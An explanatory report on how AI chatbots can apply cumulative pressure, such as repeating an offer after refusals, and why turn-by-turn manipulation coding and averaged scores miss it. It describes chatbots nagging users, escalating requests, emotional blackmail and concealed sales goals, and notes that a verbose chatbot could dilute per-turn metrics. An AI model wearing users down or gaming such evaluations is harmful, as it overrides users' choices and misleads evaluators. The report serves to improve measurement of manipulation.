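# Persistent and Cumulative Pressure by AI Chatbots, and Why Turn-by-Turn Coding of Manipulation Misses It

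## What is cumulative pressure, and how do researchers code manipulation in chatbot dialogue?

Cumulative pressure is pressure to agree that builds over a series of messages and need not be present in any one of them. People apply it in sales, families and police interviews, and AI chatbots can apply it too. Most researchers who study manipulation by chatbots label each turn (a single message by one party) separately. A session is one continuous conversation, and a user may have many sessions with the same chatbot.

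Suppose a woman uses a free chatbot to plan her family's dinners. After the first recipe, the chatbot mentions that a paid plan would store her shopping lists and asks if she would like it. She says no, thank you. Two recipes later, it says the paid plan can also resize dishes for guests, and she declines again. It asks whether a monthly version would suit her better, and she says it is still too much money. The chatbot calculates that the monthly fee is less than the price of one takeaway meal and offers to sign her up. She refuses. The next evening, in a new session, it brings up her objection to the cost and proposes a free week. She writes, "Not now." When the recipe is finished, it offers the free week again, and she says fine.

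All six proposals are polite, and none contains a lie, a threat, an appeal to guilt or an invented deadline. But five of them came after she had said no, and a reader who sees the whole exchange may well feel that something has gone wrong.

What went wrong depends on why she gave in. Perhaps the free week changed the deal and she accepted it on its merits, or perhaps she was sick of being asked. Only the second would be attrition, which means getting agreement by repeating a request until the other person gives up resisting. A transcript alone rarely proves attrition, because it doesn't show why the person agreed. A repeat after refusal is easier to establish. It means making a request again, in the same or other words, after the person has declined it. A reader can count five of these here without knowing what she was thinking.

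The chatbot could instead have asked her to save one recipe, then to open an account to keep it in, then to add a payment card for the free week, and then to let the week run on into a year's subscription. This is gradual escalation, in which requests start small or harmless and grow in steps that each look acceptable. In attrition, by contrast, the request stays roughly the same while resistance drops. Real conversations can mix the two. In the first version, the free week is a smaller request than the subscription but also leads towards it.

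### Persistence as a machine advantage

The idea that machines are better placed than people to keep asking is older than language models. It is usually traced to the field's founding text, *Persuasive Technology* (2003), by the Stanford psychologist B. J. Fogg. Fogg had spent the 1990s running experiments on whether computers could change people's attitudes, when many colleagues doubted it. The book lists six advantages that computers have over human persuaders, and the first is persistence. The others are anonymity, the ability to handle huge volumes of data, the use of many modalities (text, sound, video), ease of scaling up, and the ability to be present everywhere. Its ethics chapter also treats persistence as a moral problem, listing "proactively persistent" computers among six concerns that Fogg considers peculiar to this technology.

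*Persuasive Technology for Human Well-Being* (IJsselsteijn, de Kort and colleagues, 2006) repeats the list and adds that computers can be more persistent than people, "irritatingly so, in fact". IFTF's notes on a Fogg talk, *Using computers to change what people think and do*, describe persistence as being nagged by one's technology, usually for incremental gains. Neither remark is evidence that nagging works. IJsselsteijn and colleagues knew of hardly any studies of long-term effects, and they asked what happens when people receive the same feedback day after day.

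Fogg did not at first think that persistence made computers the better persuaders overall. In Affective Design's *An Interview with Dr. BJ Fogg*, he recalls believing until 2003 that the best human persuaders would always beat the best computer persuaders, and then coming to think that the computer could win in certain contexts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 paper, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems outperformed skilled and well-paid human persuaders. This result concerns persuasion in general and doesn't show how much of the advantage, if any, comes from asking again.

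The machines in Fogg's early work were also much simpler than chatbots. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998), for example, describes a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm whenever the wearer's pulse leaves a preset zone. It can keep doing this until its battery runs out, but it makes the same sound each time and can't respond to a wearer who has a good reason for slowing down. People ignore such devices or switch them off, and designers know this. In MIT Technology Review (2010), Zaw Thet, a former student of Fogg's who ran a mobile advertising company, says businesses must be careful with text messages to customers "so they don't turn it off".

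A language model can do three things that a fixed reminder cannot, and the dinner example contains all of them. It can rephrase a request so that the second does not look like a copy of the first. It can answer objections, as when the woman mentioned money and the chatbot used her reason for refusing in its next offer. It can also bring a subject back later, when it seems to fit. Doing this in a later session requires some memory of the earlier one, which not every chatbot has had. Burtell and Woodside (2023) remarked in *Artificial Influence* that Replika, a popular companion chatbot, had no long-term memory at the time. The largest general-purpose chatbots have since gained one. Turning off a chatbot is also less useful than turning off an alarm, because the offer arrives inside the answer that the user came for.

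A chatbot whose operator rewards long conversations has more chances to return to a subject, though a long conversation does not necessarily involve pressure. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft and is explicitly designed to optimize for the number of turns per session. By the company's own figures, it averages 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

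### What "tireless" means

Writers on AI persuasion often call these systems tireless, and the word covers at least three separate properties.

The most obvious difference is that an AI doesn't get tired, while a human negotiator gets hungry, loses track of the discussion and wants to go home. Burtell and Woodside point out that people have limited patience, whereas an AI can keep a conversation going for as long as the human partner chooses. They suggest it might therefore do better at prolonged work such as police interrogation.

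Persisting also takes less effort for a chatbot than for a person. A salesperson's second phone call takes as long as the first, so at some point another call isn't worth making, which protects people who have refused. A chatbot can repeat an offer by adding a sentence to a reply it was going to write anyway. Burtell and Woodside compare a doctor who urges a patient to exercise, and who may not see that patient again for months, with an AI that can check in as often as works best and adjust its wording based on every other patient it has dealt with. Repeated offers still carry some risk for the operator, who may lose customers if the chatbot annoys them. Thet had the same worry about text messages.

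The third property is the absence of embarrassment. Most people find it awkward to ask again after a clear no, and they worry about what the other person will think of them. Burtell and Woodside make a related point when they write that AI systems lack the reputational concerns of humans and have "unlimited social stamina". They mainly have in mind conversations with difficult people who would drive a human away, but the same reasoning extends to refusals. Whatever happens inside a language model when a user says no, it need not feel awkward and drop the subject.

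These arguments are about what such systems can do. A chatbot may have all three properties without pressuring anyone. One that stops offering a paid plan after the first refusal is just as tireless as one that offers it five more times. They behave differently because of how the developer trained the model and what the operator told it to do.

Fogg's 1998 paper defines persuasion as requiring an intent to change attitudes or behaviour, so a rainstorm that leads people to buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Machines have no intentions in Fogg's view, so a computer counts as persuasive only when the intent comes from the people who make it, give it to someone else, or adopt it to change themselves. A user who asks a chatbot to nag her about her running supplies the intent herself, which is very different from a company supplying it to sell subscriptions. Language models fit this definition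 less well, because they can influence people in ways that nobody planned. For that reason, Burtell and Woodside do not make intent a condition of AI persuasion.

There are signs that persistent pressure can lose its effect over time. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants followed a deceptive language model less and less over successive questions, while the effect of human persuaders held steady.

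### How researchers code manipulation

To measure how often chatbots manipulate people, researchers need a definition that annotators can apply to text. Philosophers and lawyers do not agree on one. The legal study *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* (Faraoni, 2023) collects several. The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson calls manipulation influence that "bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines it as action that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Daniel Susser and colleagues, writing about online manipulation, require that the influence be hidden and exploit weaknesses in how people decide. Faraoni adopts the same two conditions.

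The choice of definition affects whether persistence counts as manipulation. Nothing about the six dinner-time offers is hidden, so a definition that requires concealment excludes them. Wilkinson's definition may count them, depending on why the woman agreed. The repetition bypassed her judgment if she agreed because she could not face the question a seventh time, but not if the free week gave her a reason to agree. From here on, this report follows Wilkinson and defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. This definition does not settle the hard question of where ordinary persistence becomes undue pressure.

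Annotators cannot observe whether a message bypassed someone's reasoning, so researchers code for manipulative cues, which are features of a message that they have decided to count as manipulative, such as an appeal to guilt. They typically start by choosing an annotation unit, the stretch of text that receives a label. It can be a sentence, a turn, a pair of turns or a whole conversation. Researchers often choose turns because they have clear boundaries and are numerous. For example, a thousand conversations with twenty chatbot turns each yield twenty thousand units.

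Researchers must also set the visible context, which is the earlier text an annotator may read before labelling a unit. This determines what the annotator can notice. In the example, an annotator who sees only the fifth offer reads a friendly note about a free week. Even an annotator who sees the whole second session up to that point does not know about the four refusals the evening before.

Researchers next write a codebook, which lists the categories with definitions and examples. A good entry also specifies what does not count. For instance, the entry for "false urgency" might include any message that implies a nonexistent deadline, and exclude messages that give the real closing date of a sale. Annotators soon face the question of how to tell whether a deadline is real. They practise on the same small set of conversations, compare their labels and argue about the differences, and the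 researchers then rewrite the entries that caused trouble.

After training, the annotators label the main body of text without seeing each other's answers. Researchers in many studies now give part or all of this work to an LLM judge, a language model that receives the codebook and labels the text. The researchers check how far the annotators agree, then usually calculate the percentage of chatbot turns that contain at least one cue. This percentage measures propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative cues. To measure efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the system, researchers need an experiment that records what people think or do afterwards. On a codebook that lists guilt, threats, flattery and false urgency, the dinner-planning chatbot would have a propensity of zero out of six turns.

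The agreement check needs more explanation, because raw percentages flatter the annotators. If manipulation is rare, two people who label nearly everything "clean" will agree most of the time even if neither has read the text with any care. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of units on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two annotators label 100 turns as follows.

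| | B: manipulative | B: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: manipulative | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: clean | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 turns, so $p_o$ = 0.80. Each of them flags 20 per cent of the turns. By chance alone, both would flag a turn 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time and both would leave it unflagged 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time, so $p_e$ = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The annotators achieved a little over a third of the agreement possible beyond chance, which is only "fair" by a common rule of thumb. If each had flagged half of the turns, the same 80 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

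A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa measures how consistently annotators apply the categories they are given. Two careful annotators using the codebook above would mark all six dinner-time offers as clean, so their raw agreement would be 100 per cent. Kappa would be undefined, because chance agreement would also be 100 per cent and the formula would divide zero by zero.

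## Why can labels on single turns miss pressure that builds up?

The annotators correctly marked all six dinner-time offers as clean, and better training would not have changed their answers. They missed the pressure that built up across the offers because the researchers had asked them to judge each turn on its own.

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm that a test of single responses can miss. Emergent harm appears only after several turns. Compositional harm builds up through repetition during a conversation, even though each response can look benign. Labelling every turn deals with emergent harm, because the annotator eventually reaches the bad turn. It doesn't help with compositional harm, because there may be no bad turn to find. The dinner-time offers are an example of compositional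 harm.

### The argument in symbols

Let $x_t$ be the text of the chatbot's turn number $t$, and let $g$ be the rule by which annotators turn a text into a label, such as 1 for "manipulative" and 0 for "clean". If each label depends on the text of its own turn alone, and the conversation's score is the average over all $T$ turns, then

$$y_t = g(x_t), \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t$$

Labelling loses the relation between turns, because $g$ takes one message at a time, and averaging then loses their order, because a sum is the same in any order. The formula also leaves out the user's replies, so $S$ would not change if someone edited the dinner transcript to make the woman answer every offer with "tell me more".

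Replacing the average with another summary may not help. *Deep Sets* (2017), a machine-learning paper, proves that a function of a set of items ignores their order if and only if it has the form

$$f(X) = \rho\left(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\right)$$

Here $\phi$ turns each item into a number, and $\rho$ is a further calculation on the total. The proof covers items from any countable collection, which includes all possible written messages. The number of flagged turns and a yes-or-no answer to whether any turn was flagged both have this form, so, like the average, neither changes when the turns are reordered.

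A researcher could choose a score that depends on order, for example by giving later turns more weight. The score would then reflect the order of the labels, but not how the messages relate to each other. In the dinner example, every label is zero, so the weighted average is also zero.

Some messages refer to earlier turns. An annotator who reads "I know you said no, but" can recognise a repeated offer after a refusal without seeing any other turn. Annotators who code single turns will therefore catch a chatbot that mentions the refusal more easily than one that words each offer as if it were new.

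### Three worked examples

Suppose now that the codebook has a category for "asks the user to buy something", so annotators do mark the offers. A chatbot sends one user sixteen messages, every second one containing an offer, and she refuses all eight offers. The same chatbot sends each of eight other people two of those sixteen messages, word for word, including one offer. Each of them refuses, and the chatbot drops the subject.

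| | Chatbot turns | Offers | Share of turns with an offer | Repeats after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user, eight offers | 16 | 8 | 50% | 7 |
| Eight users, one offer each | 16 | 8 | 50% | 0 |

Since the messages are identical, any rule applied to one message at a time must give them identical labels. Scoring each conversation separately makes no difference, because the score for each short conversation is also 50 per cent.

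Averaging the scores of single turns hides the order of the requests. For example, annotators might score the size of each request from 1 to 4, where 1 is saving a recipe, 2 is opening an account, 3 is adding a payment card for a free week and 4 is paying for a year. A chatbot that makes the requests in this order has an average of 2.5, and so does one that makes them in reverse. The first user moves towards a large commitment in small steps, while the second sees the most expensive option at the start and can judge it as a large commitment. The slope of the scores does differ, at +1 per request in the first case and −1 in the second.

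Manipulation by language models seems to follow an order. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in multi-turn dialogue, plots how often each strategy occurs at each stage of a conversation. Obfuscation and sycophancy are more common in early turns, fabrication and false claims of authority in the middle, and emotional blackmail and dependency-building towards the end. An average over the whole dialogue doesn't show this order, because it would be the same if the emotional blackmail came first.

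This matters more when researchers want to know how risk changes during a conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities, and an LLM judge scored each turn for risk from 1 to 10. The conversations fell into four groups: low risk throughout, early escalation, gradual escalation, and recovery, in which the risk rose and then declined. Average scores can't reliably separate the last two. For example, risk rises steadily in a conversation scored 2, 4, 6 and 8, and falls after an early jump in one scored 2, 8, 6 and 4, but both average 5.

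Yet the same study contains the best evidence for averaging. A conversation's mean turn score correlated at 0.87 with the score a judge gave the whole conversation, so the averages account for about three quarters of the variation in the overall scores. The correlation is probably this high partly because the chatbots' scores differed so widely. On concerning behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 and the next best model, GPT-5, scored 3.02. The judge was also looking for behaviour that is often visible within a single turn, such as endorsing a risky plan. An average may be good enough for ranking chatbots by that sort of risk. But in a series of polite offers, every turn would score close to the minimum, and so would the average, even if the offers together amounted to pressure.

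The rate of requests per turn depends on the length of the conversation. A chatbot that makes five requests in 10 turns has a rate of 50 per cent, while one that makes five in 100 turns has a rate of 5 per cent. The second looks ten times milder, even though the user has faced the same number of requests. A developer could exploit this by making the chatbot more talkative. A plain count avoids the problem but treats five requests in two minutes the same as five in an afternoon, and most people would find the first more oppressive.

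The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* limits debt collectors' calls by both number and spacing. A collector is presumed to comply with the ban on repeated calls if they call a person no more than seven times in seven days about a particular debt, and do not call again within seven days of a conversation about it. But someone can rebut that presumption by showing, for instance, that all seven calls came on one day, or that two unanswered calls came within five minutes.

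### Four faults and their remedies

These failures can come from the annotation unit, the visible context, the codebook or the scoring rule. Fixing one, for example by showing annotators more context, does not fix the others. The dinner example shows how two of them interact. The expanded codebook in the table is the original one with "repeats a refused request" added.

| Codebook | What the annotator can read | Offers flagged, out of six |
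|---|---|---|
| Original | Current turn | 0 |
| Original | Both sessions | 0 |
| Expanded | Current turn | 0 |
| Expanded | Current session up to that turn | 4 |
| Expanded | Both sessions up to that turn | 5 |

The original codebook has no label for pressure that builds up, so an annotator can't record it even after reading every refusal. The expanded codebook adds one, but an annotator who sees only a single message doesn't have the evidence to apply it.

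Researchers can write a category for persistence, because people who study apps and websites already have one. They call designs that steer users against their own interests "dark patterns", and one recognised type is nagging. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) describes nagging as repeated, persistent requests across several interactions, often for something optional that the app maker wants.

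When annotators see too little context, the remedy is instead to show them more of the conversation. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowdworkers rate chatbot-style replies from 40 conversations about film recommendations after reading none, some or all of the preceding dialogue. Those who had read none of it gave more favourable ratings, apparently because they had no evidence against the reply. If annotators of manipulation do the same, short context will lead them to undercount it, which is worse than adding random error.

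More context did not always make the labels more consistent. Agreement on whether a reply was relevant, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.53 with no context to 0.61 with some and 0.70 with all of it. Agreement on whether the reply was useful rose from 0.64 to 0.68, then fell to 0.56. These were judgements about films, so the exact figures may not carry over, but researchers can't assume that a longer transcript will settle disagreements.

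LLM judges also face limits on context. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that labels long conversations in batches of 30 turns, with the preceding five rows of annotations as context for each later batch. With this set-up, a refusal in turn 20 could be out of view when the judge labels turn 40. Even seeing all the earlier turns may not be enough to label a turn correctly. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark on withheld and distorted information, points out that the same utterance can serve different strategies depending on the facts and on what the speaker knows. Its annotation process therefore uses the complete source video, including what happens after the response.

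Even an annotator who can read a whole conversation may have to attach each label to a single turn. Research on cyberbullying ran into this problem years ago, because most definitions of bullying require repeated aggression and one nasty comment does not show repetition. Yi and Zubiaga (2022), in *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media*, therefore argue for labelling whole threads of posts and replies, called sessions. Six of the ten datasets they examined consisted of sessions, and only three of those six also used a rigorous definition of cyberbullying. One reason more datasets don't use sessions is that a thread takes much longer to label than a comment. According to *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), most datasets in the field are still at the sentence level.

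A single label on a long thread shows that something is wrong but not where. For this reason, *SCCD* (2025), a collection of Chinese cyberbullying threads from Weibo, has labels on individual comments as well as on whole threads. The same combination would suit chatbot conversations, where a researcher may want to know both whether the chatbot pressed too hard and which offers contributed.

Even good labels are of limited use if the scoring rule ignores their order. Researchers can keep the sequence and use it to calculate measures such as how often a request is repeated after refusal or how steeply the requests escalate. Purohit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deception by Design*, did a qualitative version of this with a McDonald's ordering kiosk in Germany. They posed as a hurried customer and recorded, in order, 12 steps between the start screen and payment. The kiosk offered a meal instead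 of a burger, then side dishes, further items and finally a donation, and the customer had to dismiss these offers on successive screens.

The researchers also found dark patterns on the kiosk's individual screens, so it is not a pure case of cumulative pressure. An annotator working screen by screen would have flagged a problem but missed that saying no took more and more effort. The audit did not measure whether customers spent more as a result.

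### When annotators can read the earlier turns

Turn-level coding can survive much of this criticism. Suppose that annotators read everything up to the turn they are labelling and have a category for repeating a refused request. If $u_t$ is the user's reply to the chatbot's turn $x_t$, the label becomes

$$y_t = g(x_1, u_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The score can still be an average, but it now depends on the order of the turns and on what the user said. Annotators would flag seven of the sixteen turns in the conversation with one user, and none in the conversations with eight users. A category for "asks for more than last time" would separate rising requests from falling ones, since annotators would flag three of the four rising requests and none of the falling ones. These labels are enough for researchers who only want to know how often a chatbot ignores a refusal, provided they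 also have a sensible way to handle conversations of different lengths.

These labels do not establish whether the total pressure is too much. In the dinner example, the second and sixth offers receive the same label because both repeat a refused request, although many people would not mind one repeat but would object to five. There is also no obvious turn at which the pressure becomes intolerable, because each offer is as polite as the one before and adds only one to the count.

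*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes a similar pattern in mental-health conversations, where chatbots often overstep their role gradually, by reassuring too much or starting to sound like a clinician, rather than in a single bad response.

Some legal wrongs also build up over repeated acts. Barrett (2009), in *The Ends Justify the Means*, quotes the US Supreme Court on hostile working environments, which "cannot be said to occur on any particular day". A series of acts of harassment can give an employee a legal claim even though one act alone may not. In England and Wales, the offence of controlling or coercive behaviour requires conduct that happens at least twice or is ongoing. In *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), its guidance to police and other agencies, the UK government tells officers to look beyond the report in front of them for a pattern.

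Under the debt-collection rule, a collector who makes an eighth call in seven days is normally presumed to be in violation, even if that call goes unanswered like the seven before it. The eighth call has this effect only because the regulator set a numerical limit for the whole series. A collector who stays within the limit is presumed to comply but can still break the rule, and one relevant factor is whether the person had already refused to pay or asked not to hear about the debt again.

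Since $g$ can now be any function of the conversation so far, an annotator could write "by now this is too much" beside the sixth offer. But that label would be a judgement of all six offers together, recorded next to the last one. Averaging it with the labels on other turns would give a meaningless result, because the same judgement would count as one turn in six in a short conversation and one turn in a hundred in a long one. It makes more sense to report it once, as a judgement of the whole series.

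### Pressure across sessions and accounts

Labelling whole conversations works only if the pressure stays within one conversation. A chatbot might offer its paid plan once every evening for ten evenings. Each time, the user declines, and the chatbot thanks her and goes back to helping with a recipe. An annotator who reads any one of these conversations will see a chatbot that accepts the refusal. A codebook that flags conversations in which the chatbot repeats an offer after a refusal will flag none of the ten, even though the chatbot has done this nine times across them. As with single turns, a label based on one conversation cannot record how it relates to the others.

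Pressure can build up without the chatbot following a strategy. If it has no memory of earlier sessions but is instructed to mention the paid plan once per conversation, a user who talks to it on ten evenings will still see ten mentions, and will remember the earlier ones.

For similar reasons, dark-pattern researchers have begun to look beyond single screens. Gray, Mildner and Gairola (2023), in *Getting Trapped in Amazon’s “Iliad Flow”*, note that work in their field often relied on static screenshots. They propose analysing designs at three levels: within a page, across pages, and across the whole service. At the service level, effects can build up over many points of contact and often stay hidden from the user. They examine the process for cancelling Amazon Prime, which Amazon named after Homer's epic. It took five pages, and a customer who chose "Remind Me Later" had to start again from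 the beginning.

Investigators have no natural limit on how far back to look. The British law on coercive behaviour sets no maximum gap between incidents. Under the guidance, two incidents ten years apart are unlikely to count as repeated behaviour, but incidents on birthdays and anniversaries can. A researcher studying chatbots must similarly decide whether an offer in March and another in June belong to one series.

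Accounts also raise the question of whose requests to add together. The debt-collection rule generally counts calls separately for each debt, so a collector pursuing one person over a medical bill and two credit cards can make 21 unanswered calls in a week, seven for each debt, and still be presumed to comply. If the three debts were student loans under a single account number, the limit would be seven calls in total, and the same 21 calls would exceed it.

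Chatbot logs that identify users by account can miss repeated offers to one person, or show them where there were none. If someone refuses the same offer on a work account and a private one, the logs will show two users who each declined once. If a couple shares an account and each partner turns down an offer, the log will show the chatbot asking one user again after a refusal.

The CFPB considers the cumulative effect of a debt collector's contacts as well as separate counts. Its official commentary gives the example of a collector who makes seven unanswered calls in a week and also sends several emails about the same debt. The calls are within the limit, and the example assumes that the emails would be acceptable by themselves, but the commentary says that the calls and emails together are likely to be harassment.

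## What do existing codebooks record, and where does persistence appear in them?

Several published codebooks for persuasion and manipulation in dialogue record much more about what a message contains than about whether it repeats an earlier one. One has a category for a narrow kind of persistence, in which a companion chatbot ignores the user's wish to leave. Another study marks every request and refusal, so a researcher could easily count the repeats, but its manipulation scores don't use that information.

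The codebooks come from very different kinds of conversation, none involving a chatbot. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) paired strangers online and had one try to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) labelled dialogues from film scripts. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) applied *MentalManip*'s list of techniques to conversations among contestants on the reality show *Survivor*.

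*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had one language model try to persuade another, using a test framework called PersuSafety. *CogManip* also relies on a simulated user. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied conversations between a chatbot and thousands of real people.

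| Source | Unit and visible context | Length | Categories | Agreement | Repetition or escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persuasion for Good* | Sentence, within a conversation | About 10 turns | 10 persuasion strategies | Alpha above 0.70 | Foot-in-the-door, but on single sentences |
| *MentalManip* | Whole dialogue | 6.5 turns on average | 11 techniques, 5 vulnerabilities | Kappa 0.596 | No category |
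| Khanna and colleagues | Whole dialogue | Several turns, three or more speakers | The same 11 techniques | Kappa 0.429 | No category |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole conversation | Up to 15 turns | 15 strategies, scored 0 to 2 | Judge 92.6% accurate | Markers on requests and refusals |
| *CogManip* | Whole dialogue, plus the model's hidden reasoning | Four exchanges | 15 strategies, scored 0 to 10 | Judge–human correlation 0.459 | Some rules span several turns; none covers repeated requests |
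| *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | Reply to a farewell | One reply | 6 tactics | Alpha 0.91 to 1 | Ignoring the user's intent to exit |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Chatbot response; context not stated | At least five exchanges | 8 cues | Judge 94.8% accurate on clear cases, 57.3% on hard ones | No category, but participants rated repetitiveness |

Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The figures in the agreement column can't be ranked against each other because they measure agreement on different tasks. For example, the 0.596 for *MentalManip* measures agreement only on whether a dialogue is manipulative, while the 0.429 for *SELF-PERCEPT* measures agreement on which of 12 labels to choose.

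### Counting cues in single responses

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether police should use live facial recognition. About a third then read flip cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, without knowing that the researchers had told the model which side to argue for. In about half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative cues. In the others, they told it only to argue for its side and not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

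The codebook has eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning (blaming or running down an out-group), casting doubt on the user's environment, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The team picked them from a longer list after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, who considered these the most important threats to people's ability to deliberate for themselves. Propensity is then

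$$\text{propensity} = \frac{\text{responses with at least one cue}}{\text{all responses}}$$

The researchers calculate the score once per condition, pooling the responses from all the conversations, so five appeals to guilt count the same whether one person receives all five or five people receive one each. The dinner-planning chatbot would score zero because none of the eight cues covers a polite offer.

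An LLM judge labelled the conversations about public policy, the only topic on which the team had validated it. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of responses when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal.

Among participants who initially opposed the side being promoted, about 49 per cent switched after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, 46 per cent after talking to the model with only a goal, and 31 per cent after reading the cards. Both versions of the chatbot clearly changed more minds than the cards, but the three-point gap between them could easily be chance. If the cues accounted for most of the persuasion, the first group should have switched much more often than the second.

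The instructions mattered more on health, where 55 per cent switched with them and 41 per cent without. The team did not measure cue rates for that topic, so it is unclear whether additional cues explain the difference. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs if their conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely if it contained attacks on an out-group or doubts about their environment. None of the cues was significantly linked to what participants did afterwards, such as donating money. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often cues appear does not consistently predict how well manipulation works.

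This has several possible explanations. The one-sided arguments may have produced most of the effect in both versions, with the cues adding little. Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, or the model may have used them mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make them look less effective than they are. The eight cues may also miss tactics that work cumulatively. Both versions of the model had a side to argue for and at least five exchanges, so both could keep repeating a point without raising the cue count. The study did not test this possibility.

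It did ask participants afterwards, on a five-point scale, whether the chatbot "seemed to bring up the same arguments or points multiple times". For public policy, the average rating was 3.22 without the manipulative instructions and 3.27 with them. The cue rate had more than tripled, yet ratings of repetition barely changed, so a cue rate is a poor measure of how repetitive a chatbot seems to its users.

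These ratings don't show that repetition works, either. Participants found the chatbot most repetitive on health (4.25 without the instructions and 3.98 with them), where it was least persuasive relative to the cards. But they rated it nearly as repetitive on finance (3.90 and 3.85), where it was most persuasive. The topics differed in many other ways, including how persuasive the cards were. The question was also about repeated arguments, not repeated requests. The researchers made the invitations to donate or sign a petition after the chat had ended, so the chatbot could not repeat them after a refusal.

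Even the existing cues are hard to label consistently. On clear examples annotated by outside experts, the judge was right 94.8 per cent of the time. On a harder set of responses that an earlier judge had flagged, it matched the human labels only 57.3 per cent of the time. Experts then relabelled a small sample of the hard cases, and agreed with the judge only a little better than chance (alpha 0.15) and with lay annotators slightly worse than chance (−0.046). A category for repeating a refused request might be easier to apply than some of these, because finding a refusal and a later request is more concrete than deciding whether someone has exaggerated a danger.

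### Scoring a whole dialogue

*CogManip* scores whole dialogues rather than isolated responses. The researchers built 1,000 scenarios in which a user wants advice or comfort and ran each with 13 models, producing 13,000 dialogues. GPT-4o played the user. An LLM judge read each full dialogue, including reasoning that the tested model wrote but didn't show the user, and gave each of 15 strategies one score from 0 to 10.

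According to the judge's instructions, a strategy may begin in the first round and take effect in the third. Two strategies have rules about duration. The judge can mark Obfuscation if the model avoids a clear conclusion for two or more consecutive turns, and Dependency if the model withholds concrete solutions for at least two consecutive turns. These rules show that a category can be defined by what happens over several turns.

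But none of the 15 strategies covers a chatbot repeating a request after the user refuses. The closest is Doubling Down, which concerns claims rather than requests. In it, the model sticks to a wrong conclusion after the user points out the mistake. The judge found no cases in 13,000 dialogues. The researchers suggest that safety training has suppressed such overt resistance to correction. Another possible reason is that the dialogues are very short, and the category requires a user to notice an error and challenge it early enough for the model to then defend it.

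The dinner-planning chatbot would probably receive low scores here too, because its offers involve no blackmail, fabrication or false urgency. If its hidden reasoning mentioned a sales target, the judge might mark Tactical Deception, which covers a model that claims to share the user's goals while steering towards its own. But that score would reflect the concealed target, and the judge could give it after one offer as easily as after six.

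The dialogues are also short, at four exchanges each (the benchmark calls these turns). A model that made the same request in every message could repeat it after a refusal at most three times, and one that asked in every second message could repeat it only once. Adding a category for persistence would therefore achieve little unless the researchers also made the dialogues longer.

The benchmark is more informative about the order of strategies. The researchers see three stages, in which the model first controls how the issue is defined, then shapes the information, and finally applies emotional pressure. Perspectival Subversion, in which the model blames an outside problem on the user's sensitivity or inexperience, tends to come early. Feint & Bait, in which the model concedes something minor before pushing its main aim, is most common in the middle.

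This pattern comes from averages, so it doesn't prove that individual dialogues go through all three stages. A simpler explanation for the late emotional pressure is that the model tried arguments first and they failed. That would be a kind of persistence, with a new tactic for each attempt. The timing data can't show whether this happened, because they record the strategies but not which request each one served.

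*CogManip* also scores how well the user resisted, from 0 for complete surrender to 1 for full independence. Resistance scores are strongly associated with manipulation scores, falling as manipulation rises, with a correlation of −0.89 across 65 averages, one for each model in each of five kinds of scenario. But the same judge produced both scores in a single reading. The simulated user was also instructed to waver with a probability of 30 to 60 per cent whenever the AI hit one of the user's weaknesses, so real people may be much harder or easier to wear down.

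Simulated users can also distort measurements of propensity. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of responses with a cue rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent with manipulative instructions, and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent without them. They think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation.

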